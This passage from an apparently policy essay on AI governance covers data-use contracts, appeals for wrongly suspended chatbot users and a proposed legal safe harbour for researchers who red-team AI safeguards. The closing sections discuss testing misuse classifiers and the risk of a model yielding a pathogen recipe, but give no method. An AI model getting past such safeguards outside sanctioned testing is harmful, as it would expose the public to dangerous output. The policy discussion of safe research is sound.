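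Large customers can negotiate better terms. A contract can forbid training on their data, name the people who may see it, set a date for deletion and allow an audit. US medical privacy law generally requires a hospital that sends patient information to an AI company to have a further agreement restricting what the company may do with it. Contract terms can also protect information that the GDPR doesn't cover. The engineer's description of a software flaw, for example, contains no personal data, so the GDPR would mostly not apply to it even in Europe, but a contract would still protect it.

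Contracts work less well for anyone without bargaining power. A freelance journalist has to accept the standard terms, which the provider can usually change. A customer who suspects a breach may also be unable to prove it, and the contract may limit damages to roughly what the customer paid. Legislators could fix some of this by making a few terms compulsory, starting with a ban on any commercial use of conversations stored for safety monitoring. Providers would object, because the same examples help them build both better safety systems and better products. But they could ask users for permission to use the examples in products, and many users would probably agree.

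### Wrongful penalties

In most of the United States, a provider can legally suspend an innocent user because its terms reserve that right. The user can challenge the decision only if the provider tells them about it, gives a reason, and has someone other than the original reviewer reconsider it.

Under the EU's GDPR, people can ask for human review when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Losing access to a chatbot could count as significant for a security tester who needs it for work, but might not for someone who uses it for recipes. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms to explain suspensions, handle complaints free of charge and take part in independent dispute settlement. But lawmakers wrote those rules with social media in mind, and a chatbot that shows its answers only to the person who asked doesn't fit the definition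 of a platform very well.

Anthropic introduced an identity check for some appeals on 8 July 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic may ask people whose accounts it has flagged but not banned for a selfie and a passport or driving licence. A company called Persona carries out the check. Anthropic said the check would affect only a small group of users and would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts outright.

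An identity check might have made it harder for Van Rootselaar to return to ChatGPT with another account. But a passport doesn't show whether a flag was correct. The novelist's notes look the same whoever wrote them, and an explanation of which chapter caused the problem would help more. The check also makes a wrongly flagged user give up more privacy to correct the company's mistake, and it leaves a dissident who can't safely give a name with effectively no appeal.

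A fairer procedure would consider the content before the user's identity. The provider could tell the user which category of rule it thinks they broke and roughly which conversation was involved, and the user could reply without first proving who they are. A second reviewer would decide within a few days, and the account would keep working for ordinary subjects in the meantime. The provider could ask for identification only if the decision depended on it, as when a user claims to be an authorised tester.

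Providers can reasonably object that detailed reasons, like a ledger of every alert, would help attackers refine their requests. A notice could also warn a criminal that the police are about to arrive, and automated accounts could flood the appeals system. An independent body would reduce the first problem, because it could see the full record and tell the user only whether the decision was justified. Meta's Oversight Board does a similar job for social media posts, though it hears very few of the cases it receives. An AI version would need enough staff to decide ordinary cases, and providers would have to fund it without controlling its decisions. The body could also publish how often it overturned each company's decisions, which would give outsiders their first reliable estimate of wrongful bans.

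#### Researchers who test the safeguards

These penalties are a particular problem for safety researchers, because testing a misuse screen means sending it requests that look like misuse. A researcher who finds a serious weakness in Fable's classifiers may have broken Anthropic's rules dozens of times while testing them.

The criminal risk in the United States is smaller than it used to be. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the main federal hacking law merely by using legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law. But this policy doesn't stop a company from suing or closing an account. In 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting people who test AI models for bias and similar faults from the ban on bypassing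 digital locks. It thought much of the difficulty came from the companies' own terms.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), co-written by Klyman, proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, so that companies can't favour friendly researchers. Some companies already promise not to sue people who look for conventional security flaws, but a voluntary promise is least dependable for the researchers who embarrass the company most. Legislators could make both promises binding.

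Attackers would claim to be researchers, and even a real researcher who gets a model to produce a workable recipe for a pathogen has created something dangerous, though they only meant to report it. A safe harbour would therefore need limits. It could require researchers to register a test beforehand, stop once they have shown that the safeguard fails, and delete the output after reporting it. For the most dangerous biology, it could allow only tests that use harmless stand-ins. These limits would exclude some good independent work, but they would still protect a researcher testing whether a company's screens block lawful questions about elections or abortion, since the model's answers wouldn't be dangerous.
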